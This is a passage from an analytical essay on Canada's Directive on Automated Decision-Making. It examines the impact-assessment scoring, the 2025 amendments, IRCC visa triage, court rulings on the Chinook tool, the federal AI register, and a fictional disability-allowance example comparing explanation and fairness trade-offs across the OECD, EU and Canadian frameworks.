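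With 61 mitigation points the department would have reached only 79.2 per cent, and the system would have stayed at level III. The 62nd point, perhaps for documenting a procedure, would therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision. None of the other 76 points would change the level on its own.

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its raw score is near a boundary. With enough mitigation, a system with a raw score from 87 to 99 drops from level III to level II, and one with a raw score from 129 to 149 drops from level IV to level III. The drop from level IV to level III removes the need for the Treasury Board's approval and a second expert reviewer.

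The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Automate Candidate Evaluations* shows the same arithmetic for a proposed hiring pilot, which had a raw score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 28 (33 less 15 per cent, rounded). The tool placed the pilot at level I, which requires neither notice nor peer review. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, but 33 points would be level I on the present scale even without the deduction.

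### Is the deduction justified?

A deduction gives departments a reason to add safeguards before launch. It is also sensible because risk depends on both the size of a possible harm and its probability. If data checks halve the number of wrong refusals, for example, the system is less risky.

A wrong refusal hurts the farmer just as much after the department has improved its records. But by lowering the impact level, the deduction lets the department replace the human decision-maker, one of the safeguards against wrong refusals, with safeguards that may serve a different purpose. Privacy measures, for example, earn mitigation points, but protecting a farmer's data does not correct a bad decision about the farmer's claim.

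Consultation is optional for the same reason. A project that earns all 67 points for the other measures has 87 per cent of the maximum without consulting anyone, and it would still qualify with five fewer points. A department could therefore remove the requirement for an officer to decide farmers' claims without speaking to farmers, although the separate duty to consult lawyers would remain.

The guide also states that only a new assessment can change a system's impact level; implementing the measures required at that level does not. But departments are expected to do a second assessment before launch anyway. A department that finds its design at level III could add safeguards, answer the mitigation questions again and launch at level II. The incentive is meant to encourage this, but it also lets a team see how many more points it needs to reach the lower level.

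A gradual deduction would remove the jump at 62 points. Alternatively, the Treasury Board could keep the deduction but use the raw score to determine whether a human must make the decision. Safeguards would then reduce the paperwork without removing that requirement. Either change would weaken the incentive for some projects to add safeguards, and the second would make automation less useful for departments with large backlogs.

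### What happens when nobody knows the answer

Under the guide, a team that does not know the answer to a question should select the option with the lowest score. This instruction is more troubling than the deduction because, for risk questions, it counts unknown risks as low. For mitigation questions it is cautious, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm.

In the drought relief example, the team might not know how a supplier collected the weather data, or how long a wrong refusal would affect farmers. If the missing answers were worth 12 points, the raw score would be 84 instead of 96, or 49.7 per cent, which would put the system at level II even without mitigation. The team could then automate final decisions, which an officer would have to make if the team had investigated properly.

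The instruction is partly justified early in a project. A team that has not yet chosen an algorithm cannot answer many of the questions, and the highest scores would put too many designs at level III or IV. The second assessment should correct the result. But the instruction is not limited to the first assessment, and some answers may still be unknown at launch, especially if the department bought the software. It would be safer to allow the lowest score only during design and require the highest for anything still unknown at launch.

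The department completes the questionnaire itself, and the guide advises it to be ready to provide evidence on request. The Treasury Board's secretariat oversees compliance and can question an answer, as can journalists and researchers, because the results are public. Peer reviewers could check the answers more systematically, particularly under the proposal that they examine the Impact Assessment along with the system. However, a system at level I needs no peer review, so the systems that departments score too low are the least likely to have an expert look at the score.

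World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team responsible for the questionnaire calls it a work in progress and has revised the scoring method over the years. Scores from different versions are therefore not directly comparable, and a department that repeats an old assessment might receive a different impact level without having changed its system.

### What the 2025 amendments changed

The original Directive gave departments a year to comply. The 2023 amendments extended the Directive to decisions about staff, required departments to publish Impact Assessments and peer reviews before launch, and strengthened the rules on bias testing and explanations. They also added questions about why a department wanted to automate. New systems had until October 2023 to comply with the amendments, and existing systems had until April 2024.

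Work on the next amendments began in summer 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed measures to improve compliance, protect clients better and assess impacts more thoroughly. According to Macdonald, the updated Directive appeared in June 2025. It differs somewhat from the November draft. For example, the provision on legal consultation is 6.3.10 in both the 2023 text and the draft but 6.3.12 in the current version, so the Treasury Board must have added or moved some provisions after the draft.

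The Board almost certainly adopted the proposed *compliance summary*. Under the draft, the responsible official must approve this account of how the system is fair, effective, transparent and compliant, and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The 2023 text has only one reporting duty, 6.5.1, but the May 2026 guide to the questionnaire also refers to 6.5.2, where the draft placed the summary. The guide confirms that departments must now approve their Impact Assessments when they review them. Signing makes it harder for a senior official to claim ignorance later, but the signer normally runs the programme that would use the software and so has a reason to approve it.

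The draft also extended testing and monitoring to human rights. Departments would test systems for bias, accuracy and possible infringements of rights, and monitor whether the systems met human rights obligations. *Policy Summer Reading List*, a note from the online advertising association IAB Canada, lists continuing monitoring for human rights implications among the updated Directive's main elements, so the Board adopted at least the monitoring part. Canadian human rights law already applied to departments, so the change mainly gives them a reason to look for violations before someone complains.

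It is less certain that the Board adopted the duty to keep complaint records. The draft would require departments to document complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which humans overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. IAB Canada mentions "specific recourse and documentation requirements", which is consistent with the proposal but does not confirm its details. The duty would be one of the most useful additions. The EU's Assessment List includes a question about over-reliance on a system but does not require anyone to count how often people depart from its advice. If the records showed that officers had overridden the drought relief software in 3 of 20,000 claims, a reviewer could ask whether the software was very accurate or the officers had stopped reading the files.

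The Secretariat wanted to place the proposed *banned uses* in the separate Directive on Service and Digital, which covers the government's technology more generally. Its examples were similar to the prohibitions in the AI Act and included social scoring, emotion recognition, untargeted collection of facial images and predictions of crime based only on profiling. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital and the Directive* (2025), an August announcement, instead describes changes concerning internal service organisations. There is no good evidence that the Board has adopted the bans. A department that wanted to use emotion recognition in interviews would still have to complete an Impact Assessment, but no impact level prohibits a system outright.

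Another proposal was to extend the Directive to the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who report to Parliament. The government's June 2025 scope guide does not list them as excluded, so they are probably now covered. If so, the Auditor General's office would have to follow the same rule that it may have to examine in other departments.

Some proposals would remove parts of the Directive rather than make it stricter. The Secretariat suggested dropping the duty to release the source code of custom systems, because no other government rule still required departments to release code. It also proposed deleting the section on consequences, because it duplicated the Policy on Service and Digital, a broader Treasury Board rule that the Directive supports. The consequences would still apply.

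Button reports that deputy ministers must authorise systems at level II as well as level III, a rule that appears in neither the 2023 text nor the draft. If that is correct, a department that used the 15 per cent deduction to reach level II would still need its most senior official's approval, even though the software could then decide claims alone. Button also states that direct human intervention becomes mandatory only at level III, as before the amendments.

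According to Button, departments had until 24 June 2026 to make in-scope systems they had developed or bought before 24 June 2025 comply with the updated Directive.

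## The Directive in use: visa triage, the AI register and new legislation

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has published more Impact Assessments than any other federal department. One covers the software that sorts visitor visa applications. Researchers have compared this assessment with what applicants understand about the process, so this case is a good test of how the Directive works in practice.

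### How the software sorts applications

According to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*, the department first piloted the software in 2018 on online applications from China. It also used the software for applications from India, and in January 2022 extended it to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

Applicants have to pass two tests. *Eligibility* includes whether they have enough money for the trip and are likely to leave Canada afterwards, while *admissibility* covers security and criminal records. The software deals only with eligibility, using rules that officers wrote or that the department derived from past applications. It approves the eligibility of applicants whose cases are routine. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of certain people whom Canada has approved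 for a visit in the past ten years. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The software sorts the other applications by complexity for officers to assess in full, and it never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

If two sisters in Delhi apply for visas to attend the same wedding in Toronto, the software might approve the eligibility of the one who visited Canada four years ago, while the one who has never travelled waits for an officer. Both may eventually get their visas, but the one who waits may miss the wedding, so the software can harm applicants even though it refuses no one.

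IRCC reported in 2022 that the software let it assess the eligibility of simple applications 87 per cent faster, but this figure covers only one step of the process. A 2023 report by the Auditor General included similar software for spouses' applications. Tao (2025), an immigration lawyer, reads that report in the law thesis *Fair Process* as showing only a minor difference in processing times between automated and manual cases.

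IRCC checks the visa software by having officers fully assess a share of the applications the software has selected for approval. This can reveal approvals that were too generous, but it is less likely to show that the software sends people from one country or occupation to the slower queue too often.

IRCC rated the system at impact level II, at which the Directive allows software to decide alone. Having an officer make the final decision is therefore IRCC's own policy. But in its temporary programme for Ukrainians, also rated level II, software gives final approval in some cases.

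### What the department published

IRCC published the Impact Assessment on 21 January 2022, three days before it announced the extension to all countries. By then the software had been sorting Chinese and Indian applications for more than three years. The delay was probably within the rules, because the Directive exempts older systems.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the assessment gives little detail. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer. Readers can learn that the department has procedures for testing bias, for example, but many of the documents behind such answers are not public. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only makes positive decisions. That reasoning overlooks applicants the software does not approve, who may miss events such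 as a sibling's wedding.

The department also answered that the algorithm is not difficult to explain, but gave little detail on what information the algorithm uses or how it defines complexity. In *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, IRCC explains that it keeps the rules internal to help prevent fraud. This is a reasonable concern, since people who knew exactly what made an application "routine" could tailor theirs to fit. But IRCC could probably publish which kinds of information matter without revealing the exact thresholds.

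Officers don't see the rules or the software's analysis either, because IRCC wants them to form their own view. This should reduce the risk that they simply follow the software, but an officer who receives a file with eligibility already approved still knows what the software concluded.

The National Research Council, a federal research agency, peer-reviewed the model in 2018. The reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and praised the use of a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions and is therefore fairly easy to follow. They also examined how the department had dealt with the small number of refusals in its data. If officers had refused only 10 of every 100 past applicants, a model that approved everybody would be right 90 per cent of the time and still be useless. Developers can reduce this problem by training the model on fewer of the approvals,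 so that refusals make up a larger share of the data.

The reviewers endorsed retraining the model every three months and suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks. In the best-documented response to the review, IRCC kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain. This preference for an explainable model fits the Directive well, but the Directive may not have caused it, since the review took place before the Directive existed. There is no public evidence that the Impact Assessment led to changes in the software.

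IRCC acknowledges in the public entry for its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the peer review does not cover everything the Directive requires. According to Tao, IRCC did not release the review until January 2025. The 2023 amendments had made publication compulsory, and if their April 2024 deadline for existing systems applied to this review, IRCC missed it by about nine months.

### What applicants make of it

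To find out how applicants see the process, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, dated June 2021 to September 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic into 42 clusters, three of which specifically concerned visitor visas. The researchers then read and coded by hand the posts in those three, which made up about 5 per cent of the total, or roughly 160.

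In one cluster, people tried to work out why officers had refused them and how to improve an application. One post described a traveller who needed a transit visa for a four-hour stop in Canada and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The officer refused because the traveller's finances were "insufficient", and the poster asked, "Is this not enough?" In another cluster, people compared waiting times. In a third, they discussed when and how to apply, for instance whether holding a US visa would speed up the process.

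Das and colleagues describe three gaps, which they call asymmetries. The department understands how the system works, while applicants have to guess from each other's experiences (*epistemic* asymmetry). The documents present one procedure for everyone, but applicants believe that nationality and place of application affect how officers treat them (*jurisdictional*). The department rates the effects as moderate and reversible, but a delay can make an applicant lose a job offer or a parent's help after a birth, and a later visa does not reverse that loss (*temporal-relational*).

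The study gives good reason to think that the published documents don't help applicants much, but it is weaker evidence about the software. The posters rarely discussed algorithms, and officers make all the refusals, so many people would presumably have been just as puzzled before 2018. Das and colleagues did not compare triaged applications with ones that officers process without triage. People with simple, quick approvals have little reason to post on a forum, and the researchers do not claim that the posts represent applicants in general.

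Better documents could fix only part of this. Even a perfect description of the triage software would not tell an applicant who receives a vague refusal what was wrong with the application. The Directive's duty to explain refusals may not help much either, because the software does not refuse applications and a delay does not count as a refusal.

The Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* quotes lawyers who say applicants' records contain no simple note of whether triage played a role. An applicant who suspects the software caused a delay would therefore struggle to prove it.

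### What the courts have decided

Most of the court cases concern another tool, Chinook, which IRCC has used since 2018. It is based on Microsoft Excel, displays information from an applicant's file in columns and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt. IRCC maintains that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews the main rulings. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the Federal Court held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether an officer used AI. In *Raja* (2023), it rejected a complaint about Chinook because the applicant had no evidence that the tool had caused the officer to overlook anything. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* discusses two more recent rulings that require "clear evidence"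 that the tool made a decision unfair or unreasonable.

Applicants have done better when they challenged the reasons for a refusal. In *Safarian*, the judge accepted that standard phrases are not improper in themselves but set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical. In *Khosravi*, the court found that the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge did not blame Chinook, but added that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

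The most detailed ruling is *Mehrara* (Federal Court, 2024). An Iranian woman who had closed her previous business during the pandemic wanted to study management in Canada so that she could run a production workshop. The officer refused her a study permit, partly because the course did not seem a logical step in her career. The court set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained why she rejected the applicant's detailed evidence on this point.

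The applicant's lawyers had also argued that Chinook restricted the officer's judgment and that the court needed the records the tool produced. The judge disagreed because the error had no proven connection to the tool. But he criticised the department for deleting all material from its processing tools every day. He wrote that this "may not reflect best practice", particularly where the department has flagged an application with a risk indicator, a sign of possible fraud or other problems. This applicant's file had no such flag, so a future case with one could turn out differently.

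The Directive requires departments to document the decisions of automated systems. If it applied to Chinook, this requirement might have been relevant to the deleted records. The judge did not mention the Directive, and neither do Karas and Asadi in their review. No court appears to have set aside a visa decision because a department broke the Directive.

Their approach is consistent with ordinary administrative law, where a judge examines the decision and the reasons for it. But as Karas (2026) observes in *AI and accountability*, applicants have to show how a tool affected their case, and the information they need is often unavailable. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn how government uses technology and recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead.

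### Counting Impact Assessments

Treasury Board secretariat staff counted five published Impact Assessments in about 2022, when Bitar, Hall and Deshaies drafted *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. Tao counted 26 by June 2025, eleven of them from IRCC. Others have appeared since, including one for study permit extensions on the Open Government Portal in November 2025.

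No department in Tao's count had rated a system at level III or IV. This includes the Canada Border Services Agency, which uses facial recognition in a smartphone app for people facing removal from Canada. On the published record up to mid-2025, the Directive's strictest duties, such as a human final decision, had never applied to anyone. Departments may have avoided the riskiest projects, or the questionnaire may produce low scores. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because departments answer the questionnaire themselves.

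The federal AI register, which the government launched in November 2025, covers different things from the Directive, and its total is much larger than twenty-six. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced more than 400 systems from 42 institutions.

| Kind of system | Does it belong in the register? | Does it need a published Impact Assessment? |
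|---|---|---|
| AI that helps staff write computer code | Yes | No, because it makes no decision about anyone |
| AI still in development | Yes | Not until it goes into use |
| AI from before April 2020 | Yes | Only after a significant modification |
| AI at the Canada Revenue Agency | Yes | No, because the Directive excludes the agency |
| A program with fixed rules that approves work permits | Not if it isn't AI | Yes, if it replaces human judgment |

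Assessments often cover systems without AI. Of the seven published assessments that IRCC listed in *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament, three concerned such systems.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the register. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees to use. At the time of the analysis, 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent, or some 160 systems, were in production. Most decisions about individuals would require personal information, but only about 88 entries state that the system uses it, and a further hundred or so do not specify. The number of systems that need an Impact Assessment is therefore probably far below 409, but nobody can work it out from the register.

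A system for employees can still affect the public. The employment department, for instance, has a tool that highlights "essential details" for officers who review employers' applications to hire foreign workers. An officer who reads only the highlighted parts might miss something that would have changed the decision. So the 86 per cent includes some systems that the Directive may well cover.

Departments also judge for themselves which tools the Directive covers. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* states that tools need no impact assessment if they neither recommend nor make a decision, so it lists none as required for sorting study permit applications. Bitar and colleagues had warned that the word "recommend" confused departments. They wanted the Directive to cover any system that could influence a decision, even one that only recognises text in a client's documents. According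 to Tao, the Directive now also covers assessments related to a decision. Sorting applications by complexity is arguably such an assessment, but IRCC's page still uses the old test. The page does list an impact assessment as "in progress" for a spreadsheet tool that is apparently Chinook.

### What the register leaves out

Das and colleagues coded the register's entries for information about the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it and the discretion of the people who use it. They found plenty of detail on what the tools can do and how much time they are expected to save. Few entries describe how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes, and many do not mention uncertainty. One border security tool uses 28 collections of personal data to flag travellers and goods, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

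The researchers argue that the register therefore presents AI as "reliable tooling" rather than "contestable decision-making". They say omissions affect accountability because, if the public entry mentions only the software, a traveller whom it flags by mistake cannot know who should have noticed. They also note that Chinook does not appear under that name, despite years of controversy. Its omission is consistent with the government's position that it isn't AI, and shows how much the register's coverage depends on the definition of AI.

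Das and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers what departments wrote, not what they do. A department may train its officers well but not mention it in a short register entry. The register is also a first version that the government compiled largely from existing data.

The government describes the register as a way to build public trust, help departments plan and avoid duplicate projects. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa considers the register an important commitment but calls its data "pretty rough". Each entry has 23 fields, counting the English and French versions separately, and none links to an Impact Assessment. Scassa recommends adding these links, as well as information on human oversight and system performance. The links would take little work to add and would let anyone look for systems that lack an assessment.

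The government held a public consultation on the next version of the AI register from January to March 2026 and planned to publish a report on the responses in the autumn. It had promised a fuller register than the first version. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* describes one with information on how models were trained, how departments check their quality and what they do about bias. The Secretariat marked this item as complete in June 2026, citing the consultation. Its indicator for the item is whether it consulted people about the register, so the item could be marked complete before any of that information was published.

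### Weak points and sanctions

Bitar and colleagues acknowledged three problems with the Directive. Some departments had put systems into use before publishing their Impact Assessments, because the Directive set no deadline. It also did not define a "meaningful" explanation, so one department might describe in detail how it reached a decision while another wrote two sentences. Finally, it required departments to test data for bias, but not the model itself. The 2023 amendments at least partly addressed all three problems.

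They also offered three reasons for the low number of assessments: older systems were exempt, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many departments may not have known about the rule. The last reason is the most worrying because a department unaware of the Directive will not report its own violations.

By the time of that draft, the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the Directive. IRCC told Parliament in 2023 that nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach. It also reported a perfect score on the Directive in the Management Accountability Framework, the Treasury Board's assessment of how well departments are run. Yet the peer review of its visa software predated the Directive and was still unpublished at the time, so a perfect score evidently did not require a public review that covered all the Directive's concerns.

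There appears to be no public record of a sanction since then, or of an independent audit of compliance across government. With so few outside checks, the absence of sanctions is weak evidence that departments comply. Tao's description of the Directive as non-binding is formally wrong but understandable given the enforcement record.

### The bills in Parliament

An Act of Parliament could give people rights that the Directive does not. The immigration statute has explicitly allowed automated decisions since 2015, but Tao notes that the government has never issued regulations on how officials should use this power. The Canadian Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law* urgently calls for such rules.

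In 2022 the government proposed a broader law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27. It would have placed duties on organisations that design or use "high-impact" AI systems. *Canada Trends and Developments* (Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most contested part of the bill, which lapsed before the 2025 election. The Act was aimed mainly at the private sector, so it would have done little for visa applicants.

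The government tabled a new privacy bill, C-36, in June 2026 and deliberately left out general rules on AI. The bill would replace the existing federal statute's privacy rules for companies. If a company used an automated system to make a prediction, recommendation or decision that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, it would have to explain the result on request. As of August 2026, the bill had received first reading and was still before Parliament.

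C-36 would cover recommendations, so a bank could not avoid the duty by having an employee approve each result. Quebec's privacy law has given people similar rights since September 2023, but only when a company's decision is fully automated. Unlike C-36, it also lets people present their case to an employee who can review the decision. Companies that break Quebec's law face substantial penalties.

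C-36 would apply to companies but not to IRCC. It would give people a legal right to an explanation from a bank whose software rated them a poor risk, but not from IRCC if its software put their visa application in the slower queue. Federal departments come under the Privacy Act, which the government is reviewing in 2026. A legal right to an explanation from them would have to come from that review or from a change to the immigration statute.

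## One product taken through all three documents

Public bodies buy much of their software, so the people who design it often work for a company that the Directive does not bind. Suppose one such company is developing a program that reads applications for a disability allowance and recommends approval or refusal to an officer, who then decides. The company hopes to sell it to a Canadian federal department and to a benefits agency in an EU country. (The example is fictional, as are its figures.)

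According to the Government of Canada's scope guide, the Directive covers systems that recommend approving or denying benefits. The Principles and the Guidelines address the company and both customers. Suppose too that the Impact Assessment puts the system at level III, so in Canada the software is not allowed to decide alone.

| Stage | The Principles | The Guidelines | The Directive | What the team produces |
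|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Seek benefits for people and consider misuse | Assess effects on fundamental rights | Begin the Impact Assessment and consult lawyers | A written specification and a named owner |
| Data | Keep datasets traceable | Check quality and control access | Check that data is relevant, accurate, current and lawfully collected | A document on where the data came from and what is wrong with it |
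| Model choice | Let people challenge an output | Make decisions explainable as far as possible | Explain each refusal in plain language | A limit on the models and inputs the engineers may use |
| Testing | Make the system work in normal use and foreseeable misuse | Check accuracy and reliability, and avoid unfair bias | Test data and model for unintended bias | Tests with pass marks |
| Release | Make people aware of the AI and its limits | Explain the system and provide for redress | Publish the Impact Assessment and an expert review, and obtain approval | A decision to launch or to stop |
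| Monitoring | Keep managing risks and be able to shut the system down | Report and reduce harmful effects | Check outcomes on a schedule | A repeated test and conditions for withdrawal |

An engineer could not tell from the three middle columns when the work is finished. The team has to supply that itself.

### Purpose and data

The specification should state what the software is for and which uses the company rules out. This program assesses first applications. A manager might later want to run it on people who already receive the allowance, to find payments to cut. Under the OECD Principles, AI actors should address such uses outside the intended purpose. The company could exclude this use in the specification and build the software without a function for scoring existing recipients.

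The team should also write down at the start what would make it stop the project. If the department's records show that applicants wait four months mainly because doctors return their forms late, faster sorting will hardly help them. In Canada, this problem should come up because the Impact Assessment includes questions about the department's reasons for automating and the performance it expects. Under the Guidelines and the Principles, it is up to the European agency to raise it.

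In Canada the named owner is normally the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of the programme. The European agency and the company each have to choose somebody, because an engineer who finds a problem needs to know who can postpone a launch.

The company then obtains 80,000 old applications from the Canadian department, with the officers' decisions. A model that learns from these decisions also learns the officers' mistakes. The team could ask three experienced officers to decide 500 of the old cases again without seeing the original results, and require them to agree with at least 95 per cent of the original decisions. If they agree with only 88 per cent, the team has to correct the records before training the model. The Directive's 2023 text requires departments to validate the data a system uses, and in November 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that it mention training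 data explicitly.

None of this work transfers to Europe, because the two countries have different conditions for their allowances and a model trained on Canadian decisions has in effect learnt Canadian law. The company can sell the same program in both countries but has to train and test a separate model for each.

Some tests need data that the application form doesn't collect, such as ethnicity. The Digital Omnibus lets organisations use such data to look for bias without each person's consent, which worries the European Disability Forum, according to EPR's *European Parliament adopts AI Act Simplification Position*. The forum represents the kind of people whose applications the software would assess, so the team can't assume applicants would welcome a test meant to protect them.

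### Reasons that a refused applicant can use

All three documents call for some form of transparency or explanation. *Why are the AI Ethics Guidelines important?* (2019), a note by the law firm Reed Smith, argues that this matters in practice because nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing why or how the system reached it. An applicant who is told only that "your application did not reach the required score" learns that there is a score, but not enough to contest the decision.

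A usable reason has to be true of this applicant and relate to a condition for the benefit. It should also identify something that the applicant can correct or dispute. Suppose the software is a simple scorecard, which adds up points and recommends approval from 60. An applicant has 48. The doctor left blank the question about how many hours of help the applicant needs each week, and every hour is worth two points. Six hours would have been enough. The department can now write that the form lacks this information, that it affected the recommendation, and that the applicant may ask the doctor to complete it and request a review. (It might prefer not to mention the six hours, in case some applicants ask their doctors for exactly that number.)

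The team can turn this into a test. The software must list the factors that counted most towards each refusal it recommends. The testers then change those factors to values that should reverse the recommendation and resubmit the application. The pass mark might be 99 reversals in 100. Software that names the wrong factors would fail even if its explanations sounded sensible.

The requirement also limits which information the model may use. People who have applied twice before may be less likely to qualify, so including that information would improve the model's predictions. But the department cannot write "we refused you because this is your third application" if the law contains no such condition. A sensible rule for the engineers would be to leave out any input that the department could not cite as a reason in a refusal letter. This would also exclude postcodes, which may stand in for income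 or ethnicity.

With a large neural network, the team cannot read the reasons off a list of points. The team can use a second program that varies the inputs and estimates which of them mattered, but the estimate may be wrong. The applicant could then pay for a new medical report about something that made no difference to the decision and be refused again.

A more accurate model could still be better for applicants, even if it explains less. If officers follow every recommendation and 50,000 people apply each year, a network that is right in 97 per cent of cases makes 1,500 errors, and a scorecard that is right in 96 per cent makes 2,000. If half the errors are wrongful refusals, the network wrongly refuses 750 people and the scorecard 1,000. With the network's vague letters, perhaps 10 per cent of the 750 would get their refusals corrected, leaving 675 wrongly refused. The scorecard would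 need a correction rate above 32.5 per cent to leave fewer. If its clearer reasons raised the rate to 40 per cent, 600 people would remain wrongly refused, and the scorecard would be better for eligible applicants. It would also wrongly approve 250 more people than the network, and complaints would be unlikely to reveal those errors because the people approved would have no reason to complain.

So the choice depends partly on how many people appeal, which engineers don't usually measure. As a compromise, the company could use the network only to recommend approvals and send all other applications to officers without a recommendation. The officers would have to find and write the reasons for a refusal themselves, and the department would save less time.

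The Directive gives a reason to choose the scorecard. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire covers whether an algorithm can produce an explanation of how it arrives at its outputs. The 2024 draft would also require a refusal letter to describe the principal factors, for example through a decision tree or the weights of certain factors, and how officers used the output. That would be hard for a supplier whose model has no weights that could be described in a letter. The department would also need to record what the officer did with the recommendation, because an officer may refuse an application for their own reasons.

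Under the Guidelines alone, the European agency could choose the network and compensate with good record-keeping. But Article 86 of the AI Act creates a right to an explanation of individual decisions, so the agency would have to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. This requirement is less specific than the Canadian draft and leaves more room for a complicated model. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, examined the right in a study of remedies for people affected by AI.

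### What counts as a fair result

Before testing, the company has to decide what it considers unfair. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants with physical conditions qualify for the allowance, and 30 of 100 applicants with mental illnesses do. A model that makes no mistakes recommends approval for exactly those applicants, so it recommends approval twice as often for the first group as for the second.

An agency that wanted equal approval rates could require the software to approve 45 people from each group. The software would then reject 15 qualified people with physical conditions and approve 15 unqualified people with mental illnesses. Any equal number *n* from 30 to 60 produces the same total of 30 mistakes, because the software rejects 60 − *n* qualified people in the first group and approves *n* − 30 unqualified people in the second. Raising *n* from 30 to 60 shifts the mistakes from all wrongful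 refusals to all wrongful approvals.

None of the three documents settles which result to prefer. The OECD AI Principles list "non-discrimination and equality", "fairness" and "social justice" together, and elsewhere call for reducing inequalities, so both sides could quote them. The EU Ethics Guidelines call for a just distribution of benefits and no unfair bias. Canada's Directive aims for more accurate and consistent decisions, which slightly favours the perfect model, but it requires testing for unintended bias and other factors that may unfairly affect outcomes.

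When the law grants an allowance to everyone who qualifies, the department may not refuse 15 qualified people to balance its figures. But that rule comes from benefit law and covers only the final decision. If the department has enough staff to give 90 of the 200 applicants a quick decision, the law may well not specify who should go first. Equal numbers would then mean that 15 qualified people wait longer for the allowance, not that they lose it, and a reasonable official could accept that.

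The case for equal numbers is also stronger if the figure of 30 is wrong. Perhaps the medical form asks mostly about walking and lifting, so officers refused 15 people with mental illnesses who did qualify. The true figure would then be 45, and a model that matched the records perfectly would repeat all 15 mistakes. Requiring 45 approvals would correct them only if the model ranked those 15 people above the other 55 it had refused. Reassessing a sample of old cases, as the team did with its data, is a better remedy because it can show what went wrong and for whom.

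Real models make mistakes, which adds another choice. Suppose that in both groups a rather poor model approves 80 per cent of the people who qualify and 10 per cent of those who do not.

| | Physical conditions | Mental illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people approved | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified people approved | 4 of 40 | 7 of 70 |
| Total refusals | 48 | 69 |
| Refusals that are wrong | 12 (25 per cent) | 6 (9 per cent) |

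A qualified person has the same 20 per cent risk of refusal in both groups, but a refusal is almost three times as likely to be wrong when the person has a physical condition. The company could adjust the model until wrong refusals made up the same share of refusals in each group, but qualified people would then face unequal risks. It cannot equalise every error rate at once while the groups differ and the model makes both wrong refusals and wrong approvals.

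Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) noted that the final Guidelines discuss tensions between requirements at more length than the draft did. The Guidelines advise recording the trade-off. Here, a one-page record could state that the software may recommend refusal for at most 5 per cent of the people whom a panel of experts finds eligible, that this limit applies to each group separately, and that the agency accepts unequal approval rates as a result. An official should sign it, because the choice affects who gets public money and the supplier has no mandate to make it.

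The Canadian department could choose equal risks for qualified people, while the European agency could choose equal numbers in its fast queue. The company would then have sold two versions of its software, both described as fair, that treat the same applicants differently. Neither customer would have departed from the Principles.

### Can principles settle such choices?

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on words such as fairness hides deep moral and political disagreement about what they require. He also compared AI development with medicine, because the principles of AI ethics closely resemble those of medical ethics. Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, owe duties to the patient, and answer to courts and licensing bodies. They can also draw on a long professional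 history and tested methods of applying principles to cases. AI developers have much less of all this.

The comparison fits the allowance software. The engineers' customer is a government department, and they will probably never meet an applicant. They owe applicants no professional duty, and no licensing body can strike them off for choosing a bad measure of fairness. They may not notice that setting a threshold is a moral choice, because it looks like ordinary technical work.

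Defenders of principles can accept most of this and still reply that principles determine which questions a team has to ask and answer. If nobody had mentioned fairness, the engineers might have reported that the software was right 96 per cent of the time and never calculated the figures for each group. A principle that makes them calculate those figures is useful, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

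I think that holds only where somebody insists on an answer.

The company could answer the Assessment List's questions on fairness with one vague sentence that no outsider reads. In Canada, a peer reviewer should at least read the answer before launch. Medicine also relies on people to apply its principles. Doctors, ethics committees and courts settle the hard cases, and the principles give them a shared starting point.

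Mittelstadt objected to relying on principles *alone*, so the two positions are closer than they look. The remaining dispute is whether a vague word does some harm of its own. It could, if each customer who buys "fair" software assumes that the supplier means the same thing by "fair" as the customer does.

### Release and monitoring

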